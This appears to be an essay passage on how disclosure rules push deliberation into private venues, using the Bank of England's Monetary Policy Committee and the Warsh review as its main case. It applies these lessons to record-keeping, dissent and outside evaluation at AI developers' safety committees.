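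The third prediction is the hardest to test from documents alone, because people who avoid keeping records don't usually document that choice. Embedded evaluators could help by attending safety committee meetings and noting how much of the argument seems to have happened beforehand. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI has run a trial with METR and Redwood. However, these evaluators would have arrived after California's law took effect, so they couldn't compare the meetings with earlier ones.

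Surveys could cover more companies. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers in early 2026 about how they use AI tools at work. A similar anonymous survey could ask how often colleagues have suggested discussing a risk by phone or copying in a lawyer, and what reasons they gave. It would be most useful if run both before and after a new disclosure duty began.

If developers expect auditors to use their minutes against them, they are likely to keep less detailed minutes as Illinois's January 2028 audit date approaches. But an auditor may treat a missing record as a failure to follow the company's framework, which would give developers a reason to keep fuller minutes.

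## Which forms of disclosure give people less reason to move the discussion?

People have less reason to move a discussion if a transparency requirement leaves them a private place to hold it, or if being observed harms them less. The first four designs below reduce the reason to move, while the fifth tries to make moving harder.

| Design | What changes for participants | What outsiders lose | How it can fail |
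|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Nobody can react while the talks are going on | The chance to influence the decision | The delay is too short to reassure anyone, or so long that nobody cares |
| Published reasons without attribution | The audience can't single anyone out | Who held which view | An agreed text hides the disagreement |
| Confidential oversight | A small, informed audience replaces the public | Their own view of the discussion | The overseer depends on participants for access, or frightens them more than the public would |
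| Duty to record decisions and dissent | Leaving no record becomes riskier | Nothing, but they gain only if somebody can read the record | People object only where nobody is taking notes |
| Extending the rule to informal meetings | Informal venues become less private | Agreements that people would make only in private | Talks move to a smaller group |

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, has combined several of these designs. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, has nine members with one vote each. Five internal members work at the Bank, and the Chancellor, the UK's finance minister, appoints four external members.

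### The stage that the Bank kept private

In March 2014 the Bank of England confirmed to a parliamentary committee that it had long taped its Monetary Policy Committee's meetings to help staff write the minutes, and then deleted the recordings. The governor asked Kevin Warsh, who had sat on the Federal Reserve's policy committee when it was already publishing transcripts of its meetings after five years, to review the Bank's practices. For his report, *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (Warsh, 2014), he listened to recordings and interviewed everyone who had served on the Bank's committee since 2007.

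The committee met over two days. On the first, members tried to explain puzzles in the economic data, tested one another's theories and took criticism well. On the second, each member argued for a particular interest rate, sometimes using data selectively. Warsh thought that publishing transcripts of the first day could damage the deliberation that good decisions depend on. Publishing transcripts of the second day carried less risk, because members had almost finished deliberating by then.

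He therefore recommended that nobody record or transcribe the first day, and that the Bank publish transcripts of the second after five to ten years, along with the staff papers that members had read. To make up for the missing transcripts, the minutes would describe the first day's competing arguments in more detail.

Under this plan, readers of the transcripts learn how members defended their positions but not how they arrived at them. The second day was safe to publish largely because less happened there. Warsh's evidence also doesn't fully support his advice to stop recording the first day, since the free discussion that impressed him was taped. If members knew about the tapes, recording alone hadn't inhibited them, and the Bank could have kept a confidential recording for overseers. But members of the Federal Reserve's committee had also thought that nobody outside would read their words,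 so a promise of secrecy might no longer have reassured anyone.

The Bank of England (2014) accepted the recommendations and chose to publish transcripts after eight years. It also decided to publish the minutes at the same time as the decision instead of two weeks later. To give staff time to write the minutes, it planned to split the meeting into three stages from August 2015. Members would deliberate roughly a week before the announcement, then discuss policy on the Monday and vote on the Wednesday. Staff would transcribe only the last two stages.

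In effect, the Bank gave its members an official pre-meeting. All of them can attend and the minutes describe it, so it is less exclusive than the Governors' private meeting in Swank and colleagues' model. Corridor conversations would be easiest for the five internal members, who form a majority. If publication had moved the debate into the corridor, those five could have settled the interest rate without the outside members the Chancellor appoints.

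### Did the reform change the debate?

No evaluation seems to have tested whether more of the debate moved into the private stage after 2015. Testing this would be hard because staff routinely deleted the old recordings and nobody transcribes the first stage now. The Bank of England published the first transcripts under the new policy in January 2024, in *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation* (2024), and has since released those for 2017. Researchers can use them to see whether the later stages became more scripted from year to year, but not to learn what members said to one another in the private stage the week before.

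Voting records are easier to compare. Kristin Forbes, an economist who served on the committee, found that about 10% of votes went against the majority in its first 16 years but 3% from 2014, according to the New Statesman. No internal member had dissented since 2013. The decline began before the transcript policy took effect in March 2015, so transcripts can't have started it, although it looks like a conformity effect.

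Dissent has since returned, and in November 2025 the committee voted 5–4 to keep its interest rate at 4%, with two deputy governors in the minority, as Reuters reported. The minutes of that meeting, the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), were the first to include a signed paragraph from each member. Warsh had recommended publishing each member's vote by name but summarising the dissenters' reasons without names. In *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, the governor, Bailey (2025), presented the signed paragraphs as part of the Bank's response to a separate review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

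Readers can learn a lot about where members stand from the signed paragraphs. Alan Taylor, who voted for a cut, wrote that he disagreed with the committee's central forecast. Bailey voted to wait, but his reasons were closer to the minority's than any other majority member's were. Investors and traders whom the Bank consulted a week later reacted well to the changes overall, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* (2025).

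However, readers can't tell whether Bailey had made up his mind before the first stage or whether a colleague persuaded him there. The Bank is due to publish the transcripts of that meeting around January 2034, but they won't cover the first stage either.

### How long to wait, and whether to give names

Warsh wanted members to feel free to change their minds as the economy changed. If their earlier remarks came out while they were still raising interest rates, for example, they might stick to those remarks to look consistent. British business cycles had lasted about six years on average, and members had served for about five, so he thought a delay of five to ten years would be long enough to protect them but short enough for their reputations still to matter.

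The eight-year delay is longer than the six years an external member can serve, so the Chancellor can never use a transcript when deciding whether to reappoint one. The governor has a single eight-year term. The transcripts can affect what people think of former members, but they will rarely affect who sits on the committee. The effect on reputation may still be enough to influence behaviour, since Hansen and colleagues found that behaviour changed at the Federal Reserve, where transcripts are published after five years.

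The earlier invented example shows why the length of the delay before publication matters. The deal was worth 6 to the negotiators, but only 3 if they made it informally, because of the inconvenience and a 20% chance of a leak that would do them 10 worth of harm. Suppose the formal meeting carries the same risk of a leak, and its record is published after eight years, when it would do them only 1 worth of harm. A deal made there is worth $6-0.2\times10-0.8\times1=3.2$, so they stay. If the record were published after two years and did 3 worth of harm, the deal would be worth only 1.6 in the formal meeting, and they would negotiate informally instead.

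Leaving names out of the minutes also reduces the harm, but it works badly in a small committee that publishes how each member voted. If the vote is 8–1 and the minutes give one argument against the decision, readers can tell whose argument it is. Leaving names off the votes as well gives a lone dissenter some protection, but the public can no longer judge individual members. Members can also make disagreement look milder than it was, because they agree on the text together. At the Bank, they go through the minutes line by line, so a member can insist that her view appears, but her colleagues have a say in how it is worded.

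### Overseers and compulsory records

Some people outside the committee have access to the private stage at the Bank. The Bank's non-executive directors may observe the committee, read its papers and commission reviews of its work. The November 2025 minutes list one of them, Jonathan Bewes, as an observer on 27 October, nine days before the meeting ended, so he probably saw some of the early discussion. A Treasury representative also attended the meeting.

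Confidential oversight is most useful when immediate publication could be dangerous. During the financial crisis, the Bank of England secretly lent money to two large banks, RBS and HBOS. The loans peaked at £61.6 billion in October 2008, and the Bank disclosed them in November 2009. By 2014, its practice was to tell Parliament's Treasury Committee or its chair about such loans in confidence. The public would still not learn of a loan at the time, but someone outside the Bank could ask questions about it.

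Participants may still hide things from an overseer who can punish them. The directors monitor the committee but don't set interest rates, so members have little reason to avoid them. A company's employees might have more to fear from a regulator that can fine the company than from a public that doesn't know their names. In that case, confidential oversight could move more discussion out of the room than publishing an anonymous summary would.

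A duty to record dissent also works better in some institutions than in others, because it captures only the disagreement that members express in their votes. By 2014, about half of the meetings of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee had included at least one dissenting vote, and the Bank's governor had been outvoted nine times. At the Federal Reserve, Warsh counted only one dissent by a serving governor in the previous decade, although regional presidents dissented more often.

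The duty is also easier to accept if the record is shorter than the transcripts the Sunshine Act usually requires for closed meetings. A note of the decision, the evidence and any objection, worded by the objector, would leave members free to try out ideas they later drop. But it would leave out an objection that a member gave up after the chair spoke to them privately.

### When the open stage becomes a ceremony

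The political scientist Daniel Naurin has made a more general case for splitting a decision into stages. In Kleine's summary, closed committees deliberate and produce substantive proposals, and open plenaries then vote on them and hold adversarial debates that clarify the parties' differences. Kleine adds that citizens would then ask for the justification of each proposal rather than a transcript of how the committee wrote it.

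The objection is that the open stage can become a ceremony, in which members of the plenary read out statements and approve a text that the closed committee has already agreed on. EU ministers do something like this when ambassadors have agreed on a law beforehand, and delegates at the WTO's 2022 conference approved agreements without anyone speaking.

A debate that changes nobody's mind can still inform voters if the speakers disagree. Warsh describes the later stages at the Bank as mostly set speeches, but a 5–4 vote with nine signed explanations shows the public exactly what divides the committee. Set speeches are least informative when members have agreed to present a united front.

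The plenary is more likely to matter if it can still change the result. That requires members who weren't in the committee, enough time for them to read the proposal, and a real chance to amend it. But the same conditions make a deal negotiated in private less secure, so the people who negotiated it have a reason to privately win over the plenary's members before the plenary meets.

### Would a wider rule only move the talks again?

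Nobody has tested Kleine's prediction that opening ministers' lunches to the public would move the discussion somewhere even more obscure. The best available test of a broad disclosure rule is the Sunshine Act, which still moved discussion into two-person conversations, memos and talks between aides.

But the discussion became slower and no longer involved the whole group at once. The problem would be worse for 27 EU ministers, who would need 351 conversations for each to talk privately with every other. If each conversation lasted ten minutes and as many as possible took place at once, they would take four and a half hours, and still no minister would have heard the whole argument.

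Ministers would be more likely to meet in smaller groups that leave some of them out. Ministers who speak fewer languages are presumably already at a disadvantage at lunches, where there is no interpretation. Governments outside the eurozone are absent when its finance ministers meet for breakfast. If talks moved from lunch to a few phone calls, the presidency would have most reason to call the governments whose votes it needed, and the others might not hear about the deal until it was done.

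A wider disclosure rule can therefore prevent deals as well as move the talks. Each move makes the talks slower or less inclusive, and at some point a deal is no longer worth the trouble. Whether the public is worse off without it depends on what the deal would have done.

A wider rule can also cover conversations that would have happened in private anyway. In Warsh's experience, two or three members of the Federal Reserve's committee often talked in the hallway because the formal meeting was crowded, with about 60 staff in the room, and not because they wanted to avoid the transcripts. Banning such conversations would disrupt ordinary work without bringing back any debate that transparency had displaced.

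A narrower extension would cover the results of an informal meeting but not what people say there. Besides naming the topic of a lunch in its press releases, the Council could publish a list of those present and any draft that changed as a result. Outsiders could then compare the text before and after the lunch, although ministers might still avoid lunches if the changes clearly showed who had conceded.

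### One release decision with a recorded dissent

The following invented example returns to the developer whose improved filter still let through 2 of 100 dangerous requests. It shows how the designs could fit together, but it is not evidence that they would work.

Suppose a seven-member safety committee now makes the decision. It discusses the test result privately, without notes, and a week later votes 6–1 to release the model. The company's rules require a record of the vote, the evidence and any dissent. The dissenter writes that 100 requests are too few, because 2 failures in 100 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

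| When | What the public sees | What the regulator sees | What the outside evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private discussion | Nothing | Nothing | The discussion |
| Vote, one week later | Nothing | Nothing | The vote and the full record |
| Release, two weeks after the vote | The test result, the company's reasons, and the fact that one unnamed member thought the test too small | The same | Whether the public summary matches the record |
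| 30 days after release | Nothing new | The full record, including the signed dissent | Any questions from the regulator |
| Three years after release | The record without names or dangerous technical details | Nothing new | The published version, to compare with the original |

The evaluator would need access similar to an embedded evaluator's. The regulator would learn more than it does from the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires. The public would get the most useful part of the dissent on the day of release, when other researchers could still test the filter with more requests. They wouldn't need to know who wrote the dissent.

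An eight-year delay would make little sense here, because the company might have retired the model long before then. Three years is also a guess, since a sensible delay would depend on how quickly the consequences of a release become visible and how long the technical details stay dangerous.

Warsh opposed transcripts for the Bank's board that supervises individual banks, partly because it discusses their confidential data. He wanted to wait three to five years before reconsidering greater openness for the committee that guards against financial crises, which was new and dealt mostly with unlikely disasters. An AI safety committee has to discuss both confidential data and unlikely disasters. If its safeguards work, the disaster doesn't happen, and the record may make a member who gave a sensible warning look alarmist.

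The design could fail if a lawyer persuaded the dissenter to write something vaguer, in case the record ended up in court. It could also fail if the head of research phoned the other members before the private discussion and won their votes. The evaluator would then see two short, polite meetings. The evaluator could ask each member separately when they had made up their mind and whom they had spoken to, but they would have to be willing to tell her.
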